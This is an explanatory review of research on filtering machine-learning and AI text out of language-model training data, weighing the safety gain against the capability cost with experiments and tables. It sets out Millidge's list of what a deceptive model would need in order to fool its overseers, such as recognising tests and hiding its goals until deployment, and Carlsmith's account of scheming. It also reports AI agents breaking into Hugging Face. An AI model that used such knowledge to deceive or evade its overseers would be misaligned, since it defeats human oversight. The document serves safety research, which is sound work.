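# The capability cost of training language models that know nothing about machine learning

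## What it means for a model to know nothing of machine learning

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of existing text. Much of that text comes from the internet, which contains a good deal about language models, including papers on how to build them, news about the companies that sell them, stories about machines that turn on their makers, and technical discussion of how to catch a model that deceives its developers. A model trained on this text picks up some knowledge of what it is and how people oversee it.

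Some researchers have proposed leaving this text out. The resulting "ML-ignorant" model would lack most knowledge of machine learning (ML, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data), of AI systems and of the companies that build them. Whether a developer should want such a model depends partly on how much safer it would be and what abilities it would lose.

### How a model comes by its knowledge

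Developers build a model in stages, starting by collecting and cleaning text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, describes teams that filter out duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes private or copyrighted material. The next step is pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and an algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. Pretraining repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model learns a broad range of facts because they help it predict text.

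Midtraining continues the same kind of training on a smaller amount of selected data, often code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and on people's preferences between answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely.

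The stages differ greatly in size. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small research models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) on 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion of example conversations. The stages also overlap in content. Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, has said that a good part of the midtraining data for Olmo, an openly documented family of models, resembles the conversations that come later.

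Data filtering means removing chosen text from the corpus before the model trains on it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to flag harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained new models from scratch on the remaining text. Pretraining from scratch is expensive, but the alternative is to train on everything and try to remove the knowledge later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, says that a filtered model never acquires the targeted knowledge, whereas later "unlearning" may suppress the unwanted behaviour and leave the knowledge in place.

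A model pretrained on a corpus filtered to remove machine learning can still learn about the subject from midtraining documents, post-training, or a web page it retrieves while answering a question. A developer who wants an ML-ignorant model has to monitor these sources too.

### The case for removing the text

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the proposal in a blog post of 28 May 2023, *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset*. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. Millidge was concerned about a model that behaves well in training only to get through it, and comes out with a goal its developers did not intend. He argued that to do this, the model would need to know essentially all of the following: that it is part of an AI model in training, and what that means; how SGD works; probably something about its own architecture;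 that it will be deployed at some point, and that deployment will constrain it much less than training does; and what its human overseers encourage and look out for.

Deceiving people who are actively testing for deception takes more. Here Millidge thought that the model would need almost perfect knowledge of six things:

1. that it is an AI model whose goals differ from those of its creators;
2. that its creators would probably turn it off, or otherwise thwart it, if they found out;
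3. that the situations it meets are almost certainly training or tests, where it should behave well;
4. what people count as good behaviour;
5. how to recognise real deployment, when it could start to gather power;
6. that methods for inspecting its internal workings exist, if its developers use them, and roughly how they work.

A system trained on most of the internet could work out nearly all of this, though one trained on a small or irrelevant body of text almost certainly could not. Millidge therefore suggested removing the documents that contain the information. The crude version of his proposal was to drop the machine-learning papers on the preprint server arXiv, along with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites that host much of the discussion of alignment. He guessed that this would remove about 80% of the material. A single company could do it, or several could agree to.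 Authors could already choose to put a canary string in a document so that developers can find and exclude it, but this works only for documents that contain one.

Millidge accepted that there is a trade-off, since an AI that knew nothing would be safe and useless. But he thought the curve was very flat near the point where developers then stood, so they might get "large safety gains at almost no general capability cost". He ran no experiment to support this judgement. He briefly answered the worries that ML papers might improve general reasoning, that good training data is scarce, and that AI research assistants need to have read the alignment literature. He also considered the objection that a sufficiently capable model would infer whatever the filter removed. He replied that nobody knows this yet, that the filter would very likely have some effect, and that a filter that sacrifices little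 capability is worth trying even if it works imperfectly.

In 2023 this was mostly a worry about future systems, but it is less so now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment, which covers much of items 3 and 5. The amount of relevant text is growing too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. O'Brien has pointed out that, without filtering, future models will train on discussion of that incident, including detailed post-mortems. He was unsure how much this would help a misaligned model.

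A second motive for filtering concerns what a model is inclined to do more than what it can work out. If most text about AI depicts it behaving badly, a model in the role of an AI assistant may imitate that behavior. Tice and colleagues tested this by giving models a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action in several thousand invented scenarios. On the main set of questions, the base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, against 31% for a model whose training text had little discussion of AI. A third model, trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs behaving well, did so 9% of the time. Adding text therefore seems to work better for this purpose than removing it. The result does little to weaken Millidge's argument, because a model trained on stories about good AIs can still know how its overseers test it.

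### Why awareness is useful

A counterargument is that awareness of oneself and one's situation helps with many tasks. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines a property called strategic awareness. A system that makes plans has it if the picture of the world behind those plans can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. Loosely, the system could say about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

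Joseph Carlsmith thought strategic awareness was closely related to a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and notice the available routes to a goal. People who want to automate business, military or political work would therefore want systems that have it. He also thought that training on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to limit it. But he was careful not to press the point too far because, in his view, arguments of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so an AI will need it too" have a bad record. For example, one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of one's surroundings, but the self-driving cars of the time had little. He counted preventing strategic awareness among the ways developers might control a dangerous system.

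What an ML-ignorant model is supposed to lack is closer to situational awareness than to strategic awareness. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI model, how its developers trained it, and whether they are testing it or using it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the two as closely related but not identical. A model could in principle understand politics very well without knowing that it is a model, so the usefulness of strategic awareness does not automatically imply that situational awareness is useful.

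Carlsmith came closer to the question in a later report, *Scheming AIs* (2023). He gave the example of a robot butler, which must know where its body is so that it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so that it can make appointments, and its own abilities so that it can judge which tasks to accept. Much of this also holds for a software assistant that answers email and has live access to the internet. The need for such knowledge is less clear for coding, and perhaps for some safety research. Carlsmith called trying to avoid situational awareness "an important path to explore", but he did not want to rely on it. More sophisticated models are harder to keep from inferring what the developer has hidden, and some kinds of hidden information may matter for their work.

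In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith separated what a model knows about the world in general, including how machine learning works, from "self-locating" information, such as which model it is and which company is training it. A deceptive model might do without much of the self-locating information. It could decide that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do best to score well now and seek power and information later. If so, Millidge's lists include some knowledge that a deceptive model doesn't need (the item on architecture looks unnecessary), and hiding a model's name from it would achieve less than hiding the fact that training changes a model's goals.

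### Three bodies of knowledge, three grades of ignorance

"Machine learning" in this debate covers three kinds of text that a developer could remove separately. The first is technical machine learning, which includes explanations of how neural networks work and how to train them, along with the related papers and code. The second is AI discourse, which is writing about AI systems, their behaviour and AI companies, from news and fiction to safety research. The third is writing about recent technology and events in general. Most of it has nothing to do with AI, but the simplest way to exclude writing about modern AI is to exclude everything modern.

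It is feasible, at least roughly, to remove one body of text and keep another. Tice and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to remove most general discussion of AI, along with passages about malevolent non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001*, while preserving basic knowledge of AI. Some documents belong to two bodies. A paper on detecting deception in a network's internal signals is both technical machine learning and information about how a model's overseers work. A company's announcement of a new programming tool belongs to both AI discourse and recent technology.

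What a model says about itself is partly separate from what it knows about machine learning, since developers often teach it how to describe itself in post-training. A commenter on *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a discussion-forum copy of Millidge's post, reported that ChatGPT could explain reinforcement learning from human feedback but denied that OpenAI had trained it that way. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI had done this on purpose. Either way, a model like that is not ignorant of machine learning, because it has the general knowledge even though it gives a wrong answer about its own training.

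Proposals differ in how much they would remove, and it helps to fix three grades.

| Grade | Removed from the training text | Left in |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Safety tests and oversight methods | Technical machine learning; ordinary news and fiction about AI; recent events |
| Middle | Machine-learning papers and AI discourse, including text about the companies | Recent technology and events outside AI |
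| Broad | Everything written after a chosen date | Whatever people wrote before it, on any subject |

The narrow grade resembles a suggestion in the same forum discussion. A commenter thought that dropping entire sites was too crude to do much good, and proposed having GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, search the dataset for a small set of topics, such as how people will test AIs for deception. Millidge agreed that his own version was "the broadest and crudest thing that will work" and that a developer could aim more precisely. His post had already identified some information, such as exact testing protocols, that he would withhold even from AI systems trusted to help with alignment research. A narrowly ignorant model may still know that it is an AI and that SGD trained it, but it lacks the details of how people would catch it misbehaving.

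Millidge's main proposal is the middle grade, which aims to exclude nearly everything on his lists, and the unqualified term "ML-ignorant model" fits this grade best. The broad grade requires a reliable date for each document but no judgement about topics, and with an early enough cutoff it produces what researchers call a vintage model. It is not simply a stricter version of the middle grade, because a 1990 cutoff would exclude every present-day AI company but keep decades of neural network research and fictional AIs such as HAL 9000.

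### What counts as a capability cost

The capability cost of a safety measure is the useful performance that a model loses through it, compared with the same model trained without it. For a particular use *u*, such as answering medical questions or repairing software, one can write it as

cost(*u*) = score of the informed model on *u* − score of the ignorant model on *u*

where the two models have the same size, architecture, amount of training and post-training, and differ only in the text that the developer filtered. The result can be zero, or negative if the filtered text was doing harm. Comparing two commercial products will not give this number, because they differ in a hundred other ways.

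Tice and colleagues came close to the required design. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens and gave them identical post-training. They replaced each document the filter removed with one from the remaining text, so the filtered model trained on some documents more than once. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison measures the combined effect of removing the AI text and repeating other documents. Each training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip, and O'Brien has said that the team's budget limited them to simple models.

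The two models also need the same access to outside information during the test. An ignorant model with a search engine may do nearly as well as an informed one on questions about AI, but only by reading some of the text that the developer removed from its training data. A capability loss measured with search switched on therefore applies to a model that is ignorant in a weaker sense.

No single number can describe the loss of capability for every use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", strong on some hard tasks and weak on some easy ones, and notes that this makes them difficult to assess with one metric. An average can also hide a large loss in one subject. Suppose that 2% of the questions in a broad test concern machine learning, and that filtering turns half of the model's correct answers on them into wrong ones without affecting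 the rest. The overall score falls by at most one percentage point, although the model has become nearly useless to a machine-learning engineer. The loss from the same filter could therefore be quite different for a developer who sells mainly to programmers and one whose customers mostly want help with letters.

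## How the text is removed and what that does to general ability

A training corpus can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer who wants to leave out a subject needs a program to filter them. The filter will miss some of the unwanted text, which leaves the model knowing more about the subject than the developer wanted. It will also remove some text about other subjects, which can weaken the model in those areas. The loss in general ability, meaning performance on broad tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, therefore depends a good deal on how the filter works.

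### The steps of filtering

The tool that takes the least computing power is a blocklist, a list of words and phrases that tend to occur in the unwanted text. A program searches every document for them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one to keep a model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They had a language model go through 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, pick out technical terms that ordinary text rarely uses, and then check that each term pointed to the subject by itself. After dropping terms that were too common in general biology papers, they had 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

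A blocklist like this caught 98% of the relevant documents in labelled test sets, but between 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless, depending on the test set. A paper about a vaccine, for example, can be flagged because it uses many of the same words as a paper about making a virus more infectious.

A trained classifier, a small model that learns from labelled examples, can tell some of these apart by giving each document a probability of belonging to the unwanted subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on about 198,000 documents and ran it only on what the blocklist had flagged, roughly 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the midtraining documents. Building and running both filtering stages added only 0.83% to the computation of a training run.

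The developer also chooses the probability above which a document is removed. With the threshold at 50%, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, whereas the blocklist alone removed 8.42%. If the classifier was mostly right, about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed were harmless. For their main experiments the team used a much lower threshold, about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to missing dangerous text.

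It is hard to tell from test documents how well a classifier will filter a real corpus. Chen and colleagues compared six methods for Anthropic's weapons filter, using test documents that a language model had written. A large model with written instructions on what to flag did best, scoring 0.96 on a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms (1 is perfect). Running it on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used a small trained classifier that scored 0.94. They then tried adding the large model as a second check, but a model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better, not worse, on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspected that real web pages differ too much from the invented test documents. A developer may therefore have to train a model on the filtered text to find out whether the filter works.

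Most filters remove whole documents. If a long article about hospitals has one paragraph on chatbots, the filter must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filtered individual tokens, using two methods. In "loss masking", the model still reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. "Removal" also replaces them with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something about the filtered subject from reading the flagged tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

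The last step is to replace the text the filter removed, since training on less text may by itself make a model worse. Tice and colleagues repeated documents picked at random from the remaining text. Chen and colleagues started from a larger pool and filled the gap with fresh documents. O'Brien and colleagues used documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. Kyle O'Brien has since said that the choice of replacement text matters more than it appears to, and that adding general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless biology knowledge. The equivalent for a machine-learning filter would presumably be extra statistics, mathematics and other computer science.

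### Small error rates and large corpora

Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens, of which 1%, or 100 billion, are about AI, and a filter catches 95% of the AI text but wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The filter removes 95 billion tokens about AI and misses 5 billion. It also removes 198 billion tokens about other subjects (2% of 9.9 trillion). In total it removes 293 billion tokens, or 2.93% of the corpus, and about two thirds of that text is not about AI.

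In general, if a share *a* of the corpus is about AI, and the filter catches a share *r* of that and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

share of corpus removed = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

share of corpus that is AI text left behind = *a* × (1 − *r*)

When *a* is small, false alarms dominate because even a low false-alarm rate applies to nearly the whole corpus. The table varies the two error rates for the same corpus.

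| Invented filter | AI text caught | Other text wrongly flagged | Share of corpus removed | Innocent share of what it removes | AI tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 2% | 2.93% | 68% | 5 billion |
| More precise | 95% | 0.2% | 1.15% | 17% | 5 billion |
| More aggressive | 99% | 6% | 6.93% | 86% | 1 billion |

Five billion tokens is about 35,000 books, so the model in the example could still train on a great deal of text about AI. Whether this matters probably depends on what the developer wants to hide. If a million documents repeat the fact that companies train language models on text from the internet, a filter that removes 95% of them leaves fifty thousand, but a procedure that appears in only twenty papers may disappear or remain in just one. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as an example of how little text can be enough. It learned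 basic French from short French phrases scattered through English documents.

O'Brien and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why filtering worked for them but had disappointing results for other groups, who filtered out toxic language. They suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any specific knowledge. If they are right, then of the items on Millidge's lists, the details of a developer's monitoring methods are much easier to keep from a model than the fact that it is an AI in training.

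### The direct experiment

Tice and colleagues directly tested the removal of AI discourse, using a handwritten blocklist and no classifier. They removed any document that contained the name of a fictional AI such as Skynet, one of 29 AI safety organisations or one of nine AI companies. They did the same for 151 general terms, including "LLM", "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and "transformer" (the type of neural network behind most language models). They also removed any document that contained both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word from lists that included "kills", "dangerous", "extinction" and "goals".

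The program searched the full text of each document and ignored capitalization. These rules would remove an article about electrical transformers and a school robotics club's statement of its goals. The filter actually removed a podcast transcript in which the host mostly advertises a free course on networking and the guest briefly remarks that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species.

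The team knew that the filter was blunt. They wanted it to catch all 230 sample documents about AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They did not report how much of the flagged text was unrelated to AI. If AI text made up 1% of their corpus, as in the invented example, the unrelated share would be almost nine tenths. They thought the method was probably unsuitable for a commercial model and suggested that classifiers could do better. The bluntness is useful for studying capability cost, because the filter removed far more text than a careful developer would need to remove.

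After post-training, they ran seven standard tests on both models. The scores are the share of answers that were correct.

| Test | What it measures | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across 57 academic and professional subjects | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| ARC Easy | School science questions | 0.85 | 0.83 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
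| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.62 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| CUTE | Knowing which characters make up a word | 0.33 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Average | | 0.49 | 0.48 | −0.01 |

The average fell by about one point, and half of the total fall comes from CUTE, which tests spelling. There is no obvious reason why reading about AI should teach a model to spell, and results from two other models in the same project suggest that the drop is mostly chance. For one, the team trained the filtered model on a further billion tokens before the usual post-training. Half of those tokens came from invented documents about well-behaved AIs. This model scored 0.31 on CUTE. The other had the same filtered pretraining but saw the invented documents during midtraining, and it scored 0.32, almost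 level with the unfiltered model.

Scores on other tests also varied. Among the four models with filtered pretraining, the GSM8K score ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, although the average over all seven tests stayed between 0.47 and 0.48. Given this spread, a general loss of four or five points would probably have shown up in the averages, but a loss of one point is hard to tell from noise. The filtered model's abilities are thus close to the unfiltered model's, and the true loss could be zero.

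The paper also mentions a loss of 2 to 4 percentage points, but this was in models trained on unfiltered text plus invented documents about good AIs, so it doesn't measure the effect of filtering. Those models averaged between 0.45 and 0.47.

Tice and colleagues wanted filtering to improve the model's behaviour. Post-training narrowed the filtered model's lead over the unfiltered one from 14 points to between 4 and 10, depending on the instructions in the prompt. Before post-training, adding filtering to the invented documents about good AIs reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4%, but this advantage largely disappeared afterwards. The team concluded that the small gain did not justify the trouble of filtering and the risk of losing useful text. On this evidence, that seems right for a developer who mainly wants a better-behaved model. The experiment doesn't settle the matter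 for a developer who wants the model to be unable to recognise a test, because it did not measure that.

The near-zero loss in general ability is a tentative result, because the team had the resources for only one training run per condition. The models are also small, and they are weak even for their size. OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about the same number of parameters, averages 0.66 on the same tests. A model that already gets nine out of ten PopQA questions wrong can't score much lower on that test.

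The tests are also a poor measure of the subjects where one would expect a loss. None of the seven focused on programming, machine learning or current events, and if a model fell to guessing in one of MMLU's 57 subjects, its overall score would drop by only about half a percentage point.

It is also unclear how ignorant the filtered model was. Tice and colleagues say that they preserved basic knowledge of AI, which would make the model less ignorant than the middle grade requires. But "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers" were among the terms that most often triggered the filter, so it must also have removed a good deal of technical writing. The blocklist covered only pretraining and midtraining, and all the models then trained on the same assistant conversations. Without a test of what the filtered model knew about machine learning, we can't say how much ignorance came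 with the one-point loss.

### Filtering dangerous biology, chemistry and medicine

Studies of other subjects fill part of this gap, because they did measure whether the model became ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same size as Tice's. The two studies are not fully independent, because Tice's unfiltered model began as O'Brien's unfiltered model. O'Brien's team tried four combinations of filters. "Two-stage" in the table means the blocklist followed by the classifier. The dangerous-biology column gives the score on a version of the test in which the model judges each possible answer separately and guessing gives 25%.

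| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Dangerous biology | MMLU | LAMBADA | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Two-stage | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Blocklist | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

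All four filters reduced the model to about the level of guessing on this test. On a multiple-choice version, it kept some of its advantage over guessing, scoring between 34% and 37%, compared with 43% without filtering. The general average hardly changed, and in three of the four cases it rose. Most of the rise comes from LAMBADA, which asks the model to predict the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers seems unlikely to make a model seven points better at this. The jump more likely reflects how much a single score can vary for unrelated reasons, which is another reason to ignore the five points on CUTE.

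The two models whose midtraining data was filtered with only the blocklist each lost about 1.7 points on MMLU, while the two with a classifier at that stage lost a point or less. This is the one hint of a real loss in general ability. About 30% of the midtraining text was academic or encyclopaedic, so the crude blocklist was removing good scientific text late in training. Two pairs of runs are limited evidence, but they suggest that developers should put the most effort into precise filtering during midtraining.

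The ignorance was fairly durable. The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after the researchers trained them on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, far more than it took to undo methods that suppress knowledge after training. But when the researchers put a summary of the relevant paper in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered one. This is a failure for preventing weapons misuse but good news for general ability, since a model that has never read about a subject can apparently still use a document about it.

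Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect at Anthropic. Their filter reduced the model's score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model therefore kept two thirds of the dangerous knowledge the test could detect. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant drop in performance on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, or predicting ordinary prose and code. The mathematics results were noisy, worse at some thresholds and better at others. When they filtered more aggressively, performance on harmless chemistry and biology fell most.

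Rathi and Radford achieved much deeper ignorance by filtering tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An ordinary model could match their largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the training computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

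They checked for damage in biology because it is the subject closest to medicine. Filtering made the models somewhat worse at predicting biology papers, but for the same loss of medical knowledge, the token filter did less damage than the document filter. They saw no noticeable loss on multiple-choice questions about biology, the other sciences and non-scientific subjects. The gap in medical ability between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. This is some evidence against the worry that larger models will work out what the filter removed, though 1.8 billion parameters is still very small by commercial standards.

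The experience of Anthropic, a large developer, sounds less encouraging. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, has explained on X why the company did not rely on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do in those fields, and he expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Broader filtering had mixed results, and he thought making it work would probably require removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful for science.

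Wei gave no figures, and O'Brien responded by listing questions the post leaves open, including how elaborate the filter was, whether Anthropic replaced the lost documents with related harmless ones, and whether it ran all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. Still, the statement is consistent with Chen's results, since a filter that leaves two thirds of the measured knowledge in place could well have little effect on a much more capable model. Narrow filters do little damage to general ability partly because they don't remove very much knowledge.

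Whether this applies to machine learning depends on the grade of ignorance. Wei himself said that the balance could be different for misalignment, and that papers on AI control (methods for using an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm) might be worth filtering. Chen and colleagues suggested removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AIs. Ordinary users need little of the text closely related to such papers, so filtering looks more favourable at the narrow grade.

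The middle grade looks more like Wei's broad filter. Machine learning shares its mathematics with statistics and its tools with scientific computing, and researchers in many other fields use it. A filter that removes every document mentioning neural networks will also remove papers on astronomy and protein structure. Tice's blocklist had a similar effect. The technical documents and articles it caught were mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters.

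### Do machine-learning papers teach general reasoning?

Millidge anticipated two objections to his claim that filtering barely reduces general ability. The first is that machine-learning papers are unusually good training material. They contain mathematics, careful argument, descriptions of experiments and working code, and a model that learns to predict them may get better at reasoning about other subjects. If so, filtering them out would weaken the model's reasoning on those subjects too.

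Physics, economics, statistics and the rest of computer science also have proofs and experiments, so removing machine learning text may do little harm to general ability unless it teaches something they do not. The results so far are consistent with this. Tice's filtered model matched the unfiltered one exactly on school mathematics and general academic knowledge, and lost one or two points on school science and physical common sense.

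But I think this is only weak evidence against the objection. Tice and colleagues pretrained on general web text, so the unfiltered model had probably read few machine-learning papers, and the comparison can't show much about the value of reading them. Neither model reasons well, either. They solved 35% of the school mathematics problems, while OLMo 3 7B solves 86%. The team also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use to improve reasoning. Research papers may matter only to models that are good enough to learn from them, and an experiment of this size would then find no effect.

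### Is good text too scarce to throw away?

The second objection is that developers are running short of good text and can't spare any. Its strength depends on how much the filter removes, which is 2.93% of the corpus in the invented example. A developer could restore the original length by repeating about 3% of the remaining text once. Tice and colleagues repeated about three times that share with at most a small effect on their tests. *Deep Ignorance*, a plain account of the biology study by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that ran it, reports that the researchers were surprised by how little harm came from removing about 10% of the data. They came away thinking that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much.

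Better filters also reduce the loss. Most of what the example filter removes is harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary text, instead of 2%, would cut the total removed to 1.15%. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents would keep the harmless parts of mixed documents. Rathi and Radford note that precision matters more when training text is limited.

The objection is stronger for the best text than for text in general. Research papers and well-written code are a small part of the web, and developers use more of them in midtraining, where the biology study found its one hint of harm to general ability. If 1% of a corpus is about AI but 5% of its research papers are, a filter that removes little of the corpus still removes one paper in twenty, even before any false positives. The developer can't easily replace these papers with ordinary web pages, and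 repeating other papers restores the quantity but not the variety. None of these experiments measured this effect, because none trained a model that came close to using all the good text available.

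## Losing recent events and recent technology

Tice and colleagues did not test knowledge of current events, where a model trained without AI text could lose more. A developer can keep AI out of what a model learns about the present with a date cutoff or a topic filter. With a date cutoff, the model also misses every election, war, medicine and tax rule since the chosen day. A topic filter keeps recent text and removes only the part about AI, but AI has become part of many stories about business, politics, law, education and work, so the filter leaves those stories incomplete.

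### Four ordinary questions

Suppose a developer in late 2026 is choosing between a cutoff at the end of 2016 and a topic filter on text up to the present. The table gives illustrative answers that one might expect from each model, not test results.

| Question | Cutoff at the end of 2016 | Topic filter, text up to the present |
|---|---|---|
| Why is electricity demand in the news? | Describes the power grid of 2016 | Mentions electric cars, heating and perhaps data centres, but not why companies are building so many data centres |
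| Why does the United States restrict exports of advanced chips to China? | Has never heard of the restrictions | Knows of them, and puts them down to trade rivalry or conventional weapons |
| May a student use a chatbot to write an essay? | Doesn't know that a chatbot could write one | Doesn't know either, though it may know the school's other rules |
| Is translation still a good career? | Gives the advice of 2016 | Knows recent pay and vacancies, but not how good the competing software has become |

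The topic-filtered model does better on most of these, but its mistakes are harder to notice. A user can see that a model is ten years out of date, whereas an account of chip exports that leaves out AI may sound complete.

Filtering whole documents widens the gaps in the model's knowledge. If an article about the power grid mentions AI, the filter may also remove everything the article says about heating and electric cars. As more articles about schools, courts and companies mention AI, the filter removes more of the recent text on those subjects, so the model's knowledge of them starts to resemble that of a model with a date cutoff. A developer could remove only documents that are mainly about AI, but the remaining mentions would teach the model that AI systems exist and that companies sell them. This is acceptable at the narrow grade of ignorance, where the aim is to hide safety tests and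 oversight methods, but it defeats much of the purpose of the middle grade.

### Models limited by year

Researchers in finance have built models with date cutoffs to avoid what economists call lookahead bias, a purpose unrelated to safety. If a model's training data describes the 2008 stock market crash, its success at "predicting" the crash from earlier news is not evidence that it can forecast. A model trained only on text from before the crash avoids this problem.

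*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each from scratch on about 100 billion tokens of web text collected by its cutoff. Across seven general tests, the 2013 model averaged 39.4%, the 2017 model 40.1% and the 2024 model 41.8%. Eleven more years of web text therefore added 2.4 points, and some of that gain may come from copies of the test questions that reached the web in the meantime. The models are weak, however, and all three scored about 23% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, so MMLU could not show any loss from an earlier cutoff.

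In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Kelly, Schwab and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Their version with web text up to December 2024 averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense, reading and school science, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of the same size, and 66.1% for Meta's LLaMA-7B. They conclude that avoiding lookahead bias lowers performance very little and that the remaining gap is mostly due to scale. The 11-point gap with Gemma is not small, but they are probably right that the date limit is not the cause, because LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, scored higher than their model with older training text.

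An earlier group, He, Lv and colleagues, was less consistent about how date limits on training text affect performance. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong performance despite the limit. Their follow-up, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which includes a model limited to text from before 2000, acknowledges that such limits necessarily lower performance compared with current models.

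Tests of common sense and school science tend to understate this loss because their answers rarely change from year to year. Yan and colleagues also asked their 2024 model "What is Claude Code?" Its training data contained nothing about Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025, and the model made up an answer.

### How performance decays with the age of the text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how much performance falls on tasks whose material does change. They pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on five tasks drawn from news, Twitter and scientific papers, and tested it on material from different years. Each year between the pretraining text and the test material lowered scores by 0.41 points on average,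 and by between 0.59 and 0.73 points on the two news tasks. If the decline stays linear, a cutoff ten years in the past would lower scores on tasks like these by about four points.

Further training on examples from the right year did not remove the loss. But the age of those examples mattered much more than the age of the pretraining text, at 2.84 points per year. A developer could therefore pretrain on old text and recover some of the loss with recent examples in post-training, although those examples would also need filtering. The decline was steeper when the test material was newer than the training text than when it was older. It was also clear in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not in one of 20 million parameters. Larger models may lose more from old text because they learn more period-specific information.

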